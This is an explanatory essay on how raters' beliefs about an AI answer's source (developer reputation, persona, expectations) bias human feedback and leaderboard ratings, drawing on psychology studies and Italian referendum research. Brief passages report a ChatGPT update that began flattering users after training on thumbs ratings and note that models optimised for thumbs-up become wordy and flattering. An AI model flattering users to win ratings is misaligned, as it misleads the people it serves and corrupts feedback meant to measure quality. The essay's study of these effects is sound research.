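# When human raters judge the source instead of the answer in AI feedback data

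## What is a rating of an AI answer meant to measure, and what else can enter it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to rate the models' answers. People choose the better of two answers, mark a text as harmful or acceptable, or press a thumb up or down. Developers use these ratings to train models, and public websites use them to rank models. A rating should describe the answer, but it can also reflect what the rater thinks of the company behind it, the chatbot's manner, or AI products the rater has used before. A source effect is the change in a rating caused by who or what the rater believes produced the answer, when the answer itself stays the same.

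Suppose two people read the same short answer about whether a political headline is true. One believes it came from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and gives it two stars out of five. The other believes it came from Perplexity, a rival company's chatbot, and gives it four. The words alone cannot explain the gap, because they were the same. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, their responses to Grok's checks split along party lines, and their responses to Perplexity's did not. The experiment measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate, which is different from a star rating, but the source's reputation evidently affected how people took in the text.

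### How developers collect ratings, and what raters know

In paid pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and these choices are recorded as preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on training methods for the Meta AI chatbot, describes a helpfulness score learned from such choices by expert annotators. How much annotators know about the source of an answer depends on the set-up. A developer can hide the models' names, but someone who works on one project for months may well guess who the client is.

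In safety annotation, raters judge whether a text is harmful, toxic or otherwise unacceptable. The text may be a chatbot's answer or something a person wrote. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), for example, compares human raters with language models on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose texts were written by people. Even with no name attached, the wording of a text can suggest who is speaking.

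Public blind voting hides the source most thoroughly. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings exclude votes cast after the names are visible and votes from a separate mode where visitors pick the models. The votes can also be used in training, since Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the site shares some of their feedback with model developers.

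An in-product rating is a thumb, star or survey score from an ordinary user, who knows which product is on the screen. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a "Love" reaction, and Meta trained a model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether an answer would get one. OpenAI used thumbs from ChatGPT as an additional training signal in an April 2025 update. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI still called the signal useful in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

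Whether a source effect spoils such a rating depends on what the developer wants to learn. A company forecasting subscription renewals has good reason to want ratings that include users' feelings about the brand. Those feelings are a problem for a company that trains a model on the same ratings, because training can change only what the model writes. If a user pressed thumbs-down out of dislike for the company, rewording the answer would not have addressed the complaint.

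### From ratings to scores

Individual ratings are too few and too scattered to train on directly, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model as a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. They then have the chatbot answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and update the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A leaderboard uses similar arithmetic but scores each model instead of each answer.

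The usual formula for both purposes is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores by making the odds of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(qA − qB)

Here qA and qB are the scores of the two answers or models, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the website's method, estimates the scores as the values that best fit the recorded votes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) applies the same formula to browser games written by coding agents and reports each agent's expected win rate against an average opponent.

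The scores q amount to quality only if nothing besides the answers moves the votes. To allow for the source, add a term:

P(A beats B) = σ(qA − qB + β(mA − mB))

In this version, q is the quality of an answer as the rater would judge it without any belief about where it came from. The symbol m is the rater's attitude to the source, positive if favourable and negative if hostile, and β is the weight that attitude carries in the rating. If a rater dislikes a company intensely but doesn't let the dislike affect the rating, m is strongly negative and β is zero.

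In an invented example, answer A is slightly better than answer B, with a lead of 0.4, and would win 60% of blind votes. The raters then see the names. They dislike A's developer (mA = −1) and like B's (mB = +1), and these attitudes have a weight of β = 0.5. This adds −1 to A's lead, for a total of −0.6, so A wins only about 35% of the time despite being the better answer. The resulting votes look the same as votes in which B really was better.

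The formula can be regrouped as the difference between (qA + βmA) and (qB + βmB). When the names are always visible and raters broadly share the same attitudes, we can recover only these sums from the votes, however many we collect. Separating the two terms in each sum requires raters' beliefs about the source to vary while the answers stay the same. If both answers come from one known source, mA equals mB and the β terms cancel, so a comparison between two drafts from a single company is fairly well protected against feelings about that company. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating lacks this protection because there is no second answer to cancel the rater's attitude to the source.

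Arena notes that its Bradley–Terry scores can account for extra features, and it already adjusts them for style this way. A term for the source could be added too, though blind votes contain little information for estimating it.

### What the source term can contain

The letter m covers several different reactions. The simplest is the rater's attitude to the developer, which may be approval or disapproval of a company, its owner, its politics or its country. The Grok result probably belongs here. A rater can also hold such an attitude without it influencing their judgement. In *The persuasive power of large language models …*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced either as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. All of them actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people placed less human-like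 trust, meaning belief in its good intentions and integrity, in the supposedly Chinese model. Their trust in its competence did not differ, and the label made no detectable difference to how far the chatbot changed their minds. In the formula, m differed between the labels and β was close to zero. The study measured persuasion rather than ratings, and both companies were fictitious, with a nationality but no track record, so the result does not show how a famous name would affect a rating.

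A rating can reflect the rater's response to the model's persona, which is the consistent manner and character it presents, such as its warmth, confidence or humour. A user may mark a chatbot's arithmetic generously because they enjoy its company, or mark a correct answer down because they find the chatbot smug.

Expectations come from past experience and from what people have heard. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT and Claude models after reading a landing page that described it accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not closed. It is harder to predict whether expectations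 will raise or lower a rating than whether liking or disliking a company will. A strong reputation can raise a rating, but it also raises the standard the answer has to meet, and participants with inflated expectations did lower their opinion of the model after using it.

β measures only how much of the reaction enters the rating of an answer. Why any of these reactions would affect the rating is a question of psychology, which the formula does not address.

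### What looks like a source effect but is something else

If one person gives an answer two stars and another gives it four, the difference does not establish a source effect, even if they had different companies in mind. It could be random error, since people misclick, get bored and change their minds. Such error does not favour any company. It pulls pairwise vote results towards 50% and averages out as votes accumulate, whereas a shared dislike of one developer persists however many votes come in.

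The person who gave two stars might simply be strict. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a formula that gives strictness a place of its own. For scores from 1 to 5 on summaries of texts, it sets

log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect in question, and τ the difficulty of the step from score c to the next one up. A strict rater has a high ρ and takes the same amount off everything. A source effect would need a further term that depends on the rater and the source together, since it hits some sources and spares others. Sachdeva and Boudol make a comparable separation for hate speech: they report the severity of language models as raters separately from their sensitivity to which group a text targets.

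Raters' strictness also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the whole period was 17.1%. In the 2024 data, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Careless voting would have pushed that share towards one half, so it is a poor explanation for the rise. Chen and colleagues instead attribute it to raters' standards rising as AI in general improves. Since voters did not see the models' names, the change owes little to their opinion of any particular source. A general rise in expectations of AI therefore belongs with severity, and expectations belong in the source term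 only when the rater attaches them to a particular model or company.

Ratings can also differ because raters sincerely disagree about values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people of AI answers to 200 political prompts. For every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. A conservative who marks down an answer for treating a disputed premise as settled is rating the answer, and would do so whoever had written it. Strictly, then, q should differ from rater to rater, and a gap between two political groups is not by itself evidence of a source effect. The Grok experiment is stronger evidence of one because its partisan split appeared when participants knew the model's name.

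Thumbs ratings collected inside a product have faults that have even less to do with the source. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots in production, found that users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings therefore becomes wordy and flattering. These distortions come from the text and when people rate it, so they would remain even if every user believed that another company had made the product.

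### The test, and where it is hard to apply

A rating depends on the source if changing the source, but not the text, would change the rating. Misclicks, severity and disagreement about values can also affect ratings, but they don't create this dependence. A rater can't read the same text afresh under a second label, so researchers compare groups of raters. In a label-swap experiment, they show one text under different source labels, assign the labels at random, and compare the average ratings. But if half the raters score a company's answers higher because of the label and the other half score them lower by the same amount, the average source effect is zero even though nearly every individual rating has changed.

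Hiding an AI system's name does not always hide which system wrote an answer. Zatuchin, who founded a company that sells measurements of how AI systems present brands, reports in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) that a classifier can identify the system from a single response. A casual reader may miss what a classifier detects, but a voter who uses one chatbot every day may recognise its style. Morabito and colleagues caution that an anonymous protocol works only when users cannot identify the model from its output.

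In a long conversation, the user writes half of the text, so a belief about the source can change the conversation before anyone rates it. In the same experiment, this belief changed how people wrote when inventing humorous acronyms. Those who had read an inflated description sent more and shorter messages, while those who had read a deflated one sent fewer, longer and more collaborative messages. The final products did not differ detectably in quality between the groups, so output quality is unlikely to explain the gap in impressions, but the groups were still judging different conversations.

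Persona is the hardest case because much of it consists of words in the answer. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information …*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot from the same underlying model. Each searched only news outlets of its own leaning and was instructed to convey matching principles, and the interface coloured the citations blue or red. A conservative who distrusts the left-leaning chatbot may be reacting to the blue badges, the outlets it cites or the way it frames the evidence. An experimenter can recolour the badges without changing the wording, but changing the outlets or the framing changes the answer itself, so a different rating may be justified.

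## Why would someone asked about an answer report on its source instead?

A chatbot tells a user that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in 24 hours. This is the usual limit, but a rater who distrusts the chatbot's developer marks the answer as unsafe. She could have done so for at least three reasons. She may have judged the developer instead of the answer without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. She may not have known the limit, and reasoned that a developer with a poor record had probably got it wrong. Or she may have known that the dose was right and chosen "unsafe" to make a point about the developer. The developer receives the same data in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a dosage leaflet would help a rater who doesn't know the limit, but not one who is protesting.

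### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that a single process lies behind many errors of judgement. A person tries to judge one property of a thing, the target attribute, but has no ready impression of it. A related property, the heuristic attribute, comes to mind more easily. The person judges that property instead and reports the result on the scale meant for the target. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of asking people what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know the figure, so they may go by how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly.

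In the paracetamol case, the target attribute is the safety of the advice and the heuristic attribute is the rater's feeling about the company. Feelings suit this role because they arise quickly and nearly everything provokes one. Kahneman describes a study of 37 public causes in which people rated how important each cause was, how much they would donate, whether they supported political action and how much moral satisfaction a donation would bring. The four rankings were very similar, as if people had used the same feeling to answer all four questions.

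A stricter test used a short sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, mechanical in his writing and uninterested in other people. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky wrote the sketch to fit the less popular fields of study. One group ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky told this group that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, so a careful forecaster would have relied mostly on the size of each field. The group's likelihood judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

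People don't notice the swap because nothing about it feels wrong. The heuristic attribute has some bearing on the question, it takes no effort to judge, and people feel confident in the resulting answer. Kahneman stresses that people who substitute understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. The paracetamol rater would sincerely say that the dose had seemed high to her.

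People can correct the error if they notice the mismatch, or if a relevant fact or rule comes to mind in time. Clear reminders and statistical training make this more likely, while time pressure and doing a second task at once make it less likely. Even when people do correct the error, they start from their first impression and tend not to move far enough from it. A rater hurrying through a long queue of answers is therefore less likely to catch her own mistake.

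### Do the classic experiments hold up?

Kahneman gives a survey experiment on dating as another example of substitution. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked 180 American students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates (*The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, 1987; published in 1988 as *Priming and communication*). The correlation between the two answers was −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the happiness question came first, and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Asking about dating first put it on the students' minds, and they apparently used it to judge their lives as a whole.

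A third group also answered the dating question first, but a short introduction presented the two questions as a pair. The correlation fell to 0.15. Strack and colleagues attribute this to conversational habits. Someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will take "And how is your family?" to be about the children. Similarly, students who saw the questions as belonging together left dating out of the second answer. A parallel experiment, which asked how happy students were with their dating instead of how often they dated, gave correlations of 0.16, 0.55 and 0.26. Average happiness did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the effect.

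Question order sometimes matters in later surveys too, but usually less than in the dating experiment. *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures* reports that the correlation between people's ratings of their health and of their lives was 0.313 when the life question came first and 0.643 when the health question came first. But Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only small effects on well-being ratings and that the pattern varied between studies. The dating experiment therefore shows that substitution can happen in a survey, but its figure of 0.66 is a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

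The best-known experiment on mood and judgement has held up less well. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) first asked 61 students to describe a happy or sad event in vivid detail, and gave some of them another possible explanation for their feelings. They then had an interviewer telephone 84 people on sunny or rainy days and either ignore the weather, mention it in passing or say that the study was about it. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but only when the interviewer had not drawn attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people consult their mood when judging their lives, and discount a bad mood once they see that it has an irrelevant cause.

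The weather effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, notes that this is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. He describes the effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as basically zero, and an American study of a million people found none. One objection is that these surveys covered ordinary days, while Schwarz and Clore picked days when the weather should have affected people most. Simonsohn replies that the original difference came from the rainy days, which followed several other rainy days, and that the American researchers also examined unusually sunny and cloudy days without finding larger effects. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days in a large Chinese dataset. Weather may have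 a small influence, then, but these later studies did not find an effect close to the original size.

Simonsohn notes that the theory about mood could be right even if the weather hardly affects mood. The evidence for the theory is mixed. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers successfully put people in good or bad moods and found little or no change in how they reported their working conditions, health and personality. Job satisfaction was a possible exception. That question is closer to a rating of an AI answer than most of the others, but the researchers ran so many tests that the result could be due to chance.

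O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic*, found the pattern that Schwarz and Clore would predict. They telephoned 200 kidney-transplant patients who were isolating at home and asked 114 of them, chosen at random, how the pandemic was making them feel. Those patients then rated their life satisfaction 1.01 points higher on a ten-point scale than the others did, but they also rated their happiness at that moment 0.64 points higher. If the question had only helped them set a bad mood aside, their mood should not have improved, so a sympathetic question may have cheered them up instead.

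### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a general opinion of a person or thing spreads to judgements of its separate qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian lecturer. He was warm in one and said he enjoyed class discussion, but in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

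The students also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students who saw the warm interview were evenly divided on his accent, but a large majority of those who saw the cold one disliked it. To check that he had not just smiled more when acting warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two. The silent videos could not rule out a change in his accent.

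Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking the lecturer had affected their ratings of him, and most said no. They asked others whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview believed these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of the traits. If AI raters have as little insight into their own judgments, asking them whether a company's reputation swayed them will not reveal much.

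An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to the rating of AI answers because participants judged a piece of writing. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it than when they believed that an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. (The equivalent experiments with AI text come in the next section but one.)

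Later research on teachers supports part of the 1977 result. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* (1988), students who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him as more effective, more humorous and less irritable than students who had heard that he was cold. The lecturer's behavior did not differ, so the description alone changed the ratings. The link between perceived warmth and ratings of teaching looks solid. The more surprising claims, that dislike changes how people see a face and that people deny this effect, still rest mainly on the original experiment.

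A halo effect would make separate scores for separate qualities less useful to developers. If a rater's distrust of the company lowers her scores for accuracy, clarity and safety together, that one opinion will look like three independent complaints about the answer.

### Reasonable inference

An answer about a drug dose reads equally well whether or not the number is right. A rater who doesn't know the correct dose has to rely on something else, and the company's record is relevant evidence. People reason this way whenever they trust a hospital leaflet over an anonymous post. Nisbett and Wilson allow for a weak form of the halo effect in which people use their general impression of someone to fill in what they don't know. In *A "classic" revisited*, for example, students who had read that an instructor was warm gave very different ratings from students who had read that the instructor was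 cold, before either group had seen the instructor.

Using the source can make an individual rating more accurate. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 80% of dosage questions wrong. A rater who goes only by the text can tell a right answer from a wrong one 70% of the time. One of the chatbot's answers looks right to her. Its chance of really being right is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%

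The top line is the share of all answers that are right and look right to her. The bottom line adds the share that are wrong but look right. Since 37% is below one half, her best guess is that an answer that looks right is wrong. An answer that looks wrong is even more likely to be wrong. If she wants to be correct as often as possible, she should mark every answer from this chatbot as unsafe, which would make her correct 80% of the time instead of 70%.

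Her ratings are now useless for training. The developer already knew who had written the answers and was paying for evidence about the text, but every answer has the same mark, so the developer cannot tell the correct fifth from the rest. A correct answer about paracetamol counts against the model as much as a dangerous one. Hiring more raters who reason as she does would produce more identical marks. If five raters instead judged only the text and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 84% of the time, and the developer could use it to identify which answers to fix.

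A developer's reputation also takes time to catch up when its answers improve. If the developer corrected every dosage answer tomorrow, raters who relied on its record would keep marking the answers as unsafe until they heard about the improvement.

This defence of using the source is strongest when checking the answer is impossible or difficult. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in the *Handbook of Theories of Social Psychology*, describe a theory in which people prefer to save effort but keep working until they are as confident as they want to be. A rater with a firm opinion of a company may reach that point before she has read the answer properly. If she could have looked up the paracetamol limit in a minute, she relied on the company's record to avoid work, and her rating is less accurate than it could have been.

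### Deliberate expression

A rater can also give a low rating to an answer they know is good. A protest rating is a low rating meant to punish the developer, whatever the quality of the answer. It resembles what political scientists call a second-order vote, in which people use a vote on one question to reward or punish someone over a different issue.

The main experimental evidence comes from consumer surveys. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes work by David Gal and Derek Rucker, who argue that people with strong opinions on a subject the survey leaves out will express them through the questions it does contain. A diner who enjoyed the food but resented the waiter may give the food a low score if the form covers nothing else. In one experiment, volunteers learned that a snack bar came from either a moral or an immoral company, then rated the bar's quality from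 pictures. Those who could not add comments let their opinion of the company's morals affect their ratings, especially if they considered corporate morality important when shopping.

Another experiment showed that raters may also use a score to send a favourable message. Volunteers imagined an excellent meal at a newly refurbished restaurant and then rated its décor and lighting. Among those who thought these ratings might convey their opinion of the restaurant, scores were higher when they did not expect a chance to comment than when they did. Neither substitution nor inference readily explains why expecting to comment would change these ratings.

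A third experiment is less conclusive. Volunteers read about a woman who spent $250 on a fondue set and used it once. They rated her as less intelligent if the intelligence question came before a question about wastefulness than if it came after. Gal and Rucker take this to mean that people who had not yet been able to call her wasteful used the intelligence question to do so. But the rule of conversation that Strack and colleagues describe would produce the same result without anyone trying to send a message, since people who had already called her wasteful might leave that out of their next answer. All three experiments also used imagined or pictured situations, and a comment box may be less likely to satisfy a customer with a real grievance.

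Political surveys have a related problem. *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) finds that asking people whether a scandal has made them less likely to vote for a politician is a bad way to measure change, largely because people answer a different question. Someone who would never have voted for the politician can still say "less likely" to express disapproval. They may do this deliberately or without noticing, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

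### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different responses when a researcher changes one thing about the rating task. The table shows these predictions for the correct answer about paracetamol, which the distrustful rater marked as unsafe.

| Change to the task | Attribute substitution | Reasonable inference | Deliberate expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the official dosage limit | The rating improves, perhaps only partly | The rating changes to safe | The rating stays unsafe |
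| Point out that feelings about the company may be affecting the rating | The rating improves if she recognises the influence | Little change, because she thinks the company's record is relevant | Little change, because she already knows |
| Promise a separate place to comment on the company | Little change | Little change | The rating changes to safe, if commenting satisfies her |

The reminder needs careful wording. In the dating experiments, bringing a subject to mind increased its influence on the next answer, and the influence shrank only when the introduction made clear that the two questions were separate parts of one topic. A survey that asks raters what they think of a company before asking about its answers could therefore create the effect it is trying to detect. An instruction to ignore the company differs from a reminder, because a rater who was making a reasonable inference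 from the company's record might obey the instruction even though she considers that record good evidence.

Substitution and inference are the hardest pair to separate, because the heuristic attribute is often a fairly good guide. Kahneman's example is judging how far away mountains are by how blurred they look. Blur does indicate distance, but on a hazy day it makes mountains seem further away than they are, even to people who can see the haze. Distrust of a company can likewise be justified on average but wrong about a particular answer. A better test is to vary what raters learn about the company. If raters are reasoning from its record, news that its medical answers have become more accurate should improve their ratings, while news that its chief executive mistreated staff should have little effect, because it is weak evidence about drug doses. If the news about the chief executive lowers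 safety ratings as much as news of medical errors would, raters are reacting to their dislike of the company, whether they realise it or not. Promising them a comment box can then help to separate unnoticed substitution from protest.

*How Can We Tell When a Heuristic Has Been Used?* recommends that researchers both manipulate and measure people's use of a mental shortcut. Here, they could change the company's apparent record and ask raters how accurate they think the company's medical answers are. This question should come after the rating, so that it doesn't act as a reminder. It should be about the company rather than what influenced their ratings, because the students in the halo experiment could not say what had influenced them.

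A rater's reasons can also change over time. Gal suggests that people who criticise a restaurant's food to complain about something else may come to believe the criticism. A rater who at first marks good answers as unsafe in protest could come to sincerely distrust them, and by then a comment box would no longer change her ratings.

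## What do elections and referendums show about votes cast on a different question?

Political scientists have studied second-order votes, the counterpart of protest ratings, for more than forty years. The main theory comes from the first direct elections to the European Parliament, in 1979. The Parliament had little power, and the elections did not decide who governed any of the nine countries taking part. Reif and Schmitt (1980), in *Nine Second-Order National Elections*, argued that people therefore voted largely on national politics. They called these second-order elections, and used "first-order" for elections that decide who governs the country. Local elections and by-elections are also second-order.

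### What the theory predicts

The theory assumes that less is at stake in an election that will not change the government. Fewer people vote, and some never learn of the election because the campaign is quiet. Large parties lose votes because some of their usual supporters prefer a smaller party and back the large one only when the choice of government depends on it. Governing parties lose votes because opposition supporters are keener to turn out, and because some government supporters vote for the opposition to pressure their own side. These losses should be heaviest midway between national elections, when governments are usually least popular.

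Most of the 1979 results fitted the theory. Turnout was lower than in the previous national election in eight of the nine countries, by 43 percentage points in the United Kingdom but only 2.4 in Belgium, where voting was compulsory. The exception, Luxembourg, held its national election on the same day. Large parties lost ground everywhere except Luxembourg. Reif and Schmitt also count the results for governing parties as matching the theory in seven of eight countries. One of the seven is the United Kingdom, where the governing Conservatives gained 4.5 points. They had won a national election a few weeks earlier, and the theory predicts that a new government will gain further support. Because the prediction for governing parties allows for both losses and gains, it is harder to prove wrong.

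Reif and Schmitt also expected more spoiled ballots, because voters with little to lose can reject every party. The share rose in five of the eight countries with available figures. It fell in Denmark, Germany and Italy, where voters had a wider choice of parties than before, including the German Greens and a Danish movement opposed to the European Community. Reif and Schmitt suggest that these parties gave discontented voters another way to protest. Gal and Rucker found a similar result in their restaurant experiment, where people could also express their views in a comment.

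In *Still second-order?*, Ehin and Talving (2021) tested the theory on all 175 national contests for the European Parliament between 1979 and 2019. Turnout was nearly always lower than in national elections, although the gap narrowed in 2019. A party's size was the best predictor of its losses. Governing parties lost votes in most election years, but the extra mid-term penalty appeared in only some of them.

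These totals cannot show why people voted as they did. A large governing party may lose votes both from people who switch to a small party they like better and from people who want to punish it over national affairs. Only the second group resembles the distrustful rater, since the first is answering the question on the ballot more honestly. Ehin and Talving cite surveys in which people switched parties to punish their national government, and others in which opinions about the European Union influenced the vote.

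Scholars also disagree about the 2024 elections. Katsanidou (2025), in *Stock-taking of the 2024 European Parliament Elections*, still calls them second-order because they produce no national government. EU Center Illinois' *European Parliament Elections Consolidate Their “Second Order” Status* (2024) makes the stronger claim that people used them to send signals to national politicians. The Loop's *Are European Parliament elections really ‘second-order elections’?* argues that the label needs rethinking, partly because the results now predict national trends. But European results could predict national ones because people vote on national politics in both. To find out what voters had in mind, researchers need evidence about individuals, and the best such evidence comes from referendums.

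### One sentence about the Italian government

In December 2016 Italians voted on a constitutional reform that would have reduced the size and powers of the Senate and moved some powers from the regions to the central state. The prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had promised to resign if he lost. About 59% voted No, and he resigned.

A few weeks before the vote, Colombo, De Angelis and Morisi (2016), in *New survey evidence*, tested whether Renzi's backing was reducing support for the reform. They recontacted a panel of 2,279 voters they had already interviewed and randomly assigned them to read an argument for the reform, an argument against it, or a sentence describing it as "one of the key points of Matteo Renzi's government". A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the reform from 0 to 10.

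*Taking Cues from the Government* (De Angelis, Colombo and Morisi, 2019) reports the full results. Support averaged about 4.7 in the control group and was 0.6 points lower among people who had read the sentence about the government. The standard error was 0.34, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 0.1. The effect is therefore significant at the looser 90% level that the researchers used, but narrowly misses significance at the usual 95% level.

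De Angelis and colleagues think the true effect of Renzi's backing was larger than the experiment measured, because most people already knew whose reform it was and the sentence only reminded them. The experiment therefore resembles a label-swap experiment in which the control group could mostly guess the label. The effect was clearest among people who knew very little about politics and among supporters of opposition parties. It was presumably negative because the government was unpopular, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 10. Renzi had tied himself to the reform when he was still the country's most popular leader, and at that time the same sentence might have raised support.

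The comparison with the arguments is less secure. In the 2019 analysis of 828 people, neither argument made a noticeable difference. In the researchers' first analysis, which covered 1,526 people and adjusted for their earlier views of the reform, the argument against the reform also lowered support. Both analyses provide evidence that naming the government had an effect.

De Angelis and colleagues then estimated how many people had voted on the government and how many on the reform. They fitted two models of the vote at once, one based on people's opinions of Renzi and his government and the other on their agreement with four parts of the reform. The government model better explained 67% of votes, and the reform model 33%. Among the least knowledgeable voters, the government model better explained about 70% of votes, compared with about 20% among the most knowledgeable. De Angelis and colleagues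 conclude that attribute substitution led most voters to judge the government instead of the reform.

The 67% figure deserves some caution because it seems to depend on how the researchers set up the models. In an ordinary regression on the same survey, the two influences looked almost equal. Moving from a low to a high opinion of Renzi and his government raised the predicted chance of a Yes vote from 7% to 75%, while moving from low to high agreement with the reform raised it from 3% to 67%. When the researchers added party allegiance to their paired models, the government model's share was lower than the original figure for every group, at 60% for opposition supporters and between 34% and 43% for everyone else.

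It is also unclear whether people who voted on the government had misread the question. Renzi had promised to resign if the reform failed, so a No vote would stop the reform and probably remove him from office, and a voter could reasonably care more about removing him. De Angelis and colleagues argue that deliberate tactics cannot explain the pattern, because the least informed voters relied most on their opinion of the government. But a voter could deliberately try to remove Renzi without knowing what the Senate does. Substitution and deliberate expression can produce the same vote, just as they can produce the same AI rating.

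### The economy and the Italian vote

*Economic Voting in Direct Democracy* (Leininger, 2019) reports a much larger number from a separate survey of 3,050 Italians. In its model, people who thought the economy had become much worse over the past year had a 12% chance of voting Yes, compared with 88% for people who thought it had improved a lot. The reform had little to do with the economy, so the 76-point gap looks like strong evidence that people were rewarding or punishing the government.

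This is only a correlation, however. All the respondents lived in the same national economy, so something else must explain why they saw it so differently. Party loyalty is one likely cause, since supporters of a government tend to think the economy is doing well. They would also tend to vote for the government's reform, so views of the economy would correlate with votes even if nobody voted on the economy. Leininger asked about the economy before the referendum, which prevents the result from affecting people's answers but does not rule out the influence of party loyalty.

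Each step up the five-point economic scale multiplied the odds of a Yes vote by about 2.7, but by only about 1.2 when comparing people with the same approval of the government. Leininger points out that adjusting for approval may remove too much of the relationship. If a bad economy makes people disapprove of the government, and disapproval makes them vote No, then approval is part of how the economy affects the vote. The survey cannot establish which opinion came first. People who are worried about the economy may also avoid any large change, without meaning to punish anyone. Leininger takes this explanation from earlier research on American ballot measures.

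The 76-point gap and the 0.6-point drop in the experiment measure different things. Leininger compared people who already held different opinions, whereas the experiment reminded similar people of the same fact. The full effect of Renzi's backing could be well above the experimental figure, and neither study measures it. Similarly, if people who dislike an AI company give its answers low ratings, they may be judging the company, or they may dislike it because its answers have served them badly. Showing the company's name to raters at random avoids this problem but measures only what the name adds to whatever they already suspect.

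### A second Italian vote, without Renzi

The package that Italians rejected in 2016 included a smaller parliament. In 2020, 70% of voters approved a reform that cut the number of deputies from 630 to 400 and elected senators from 315 to 200.

Some evidence suggests that voters had liked the idea all along and had rejected it because of Renzi. In the 2016 panel, about three-quarters of people wanted fewer senators, as did two-thirds of those who opposed the reform as a whole. In 2020 no politician had staked a career on the result, and the new prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, was more popular than Renzi had been.

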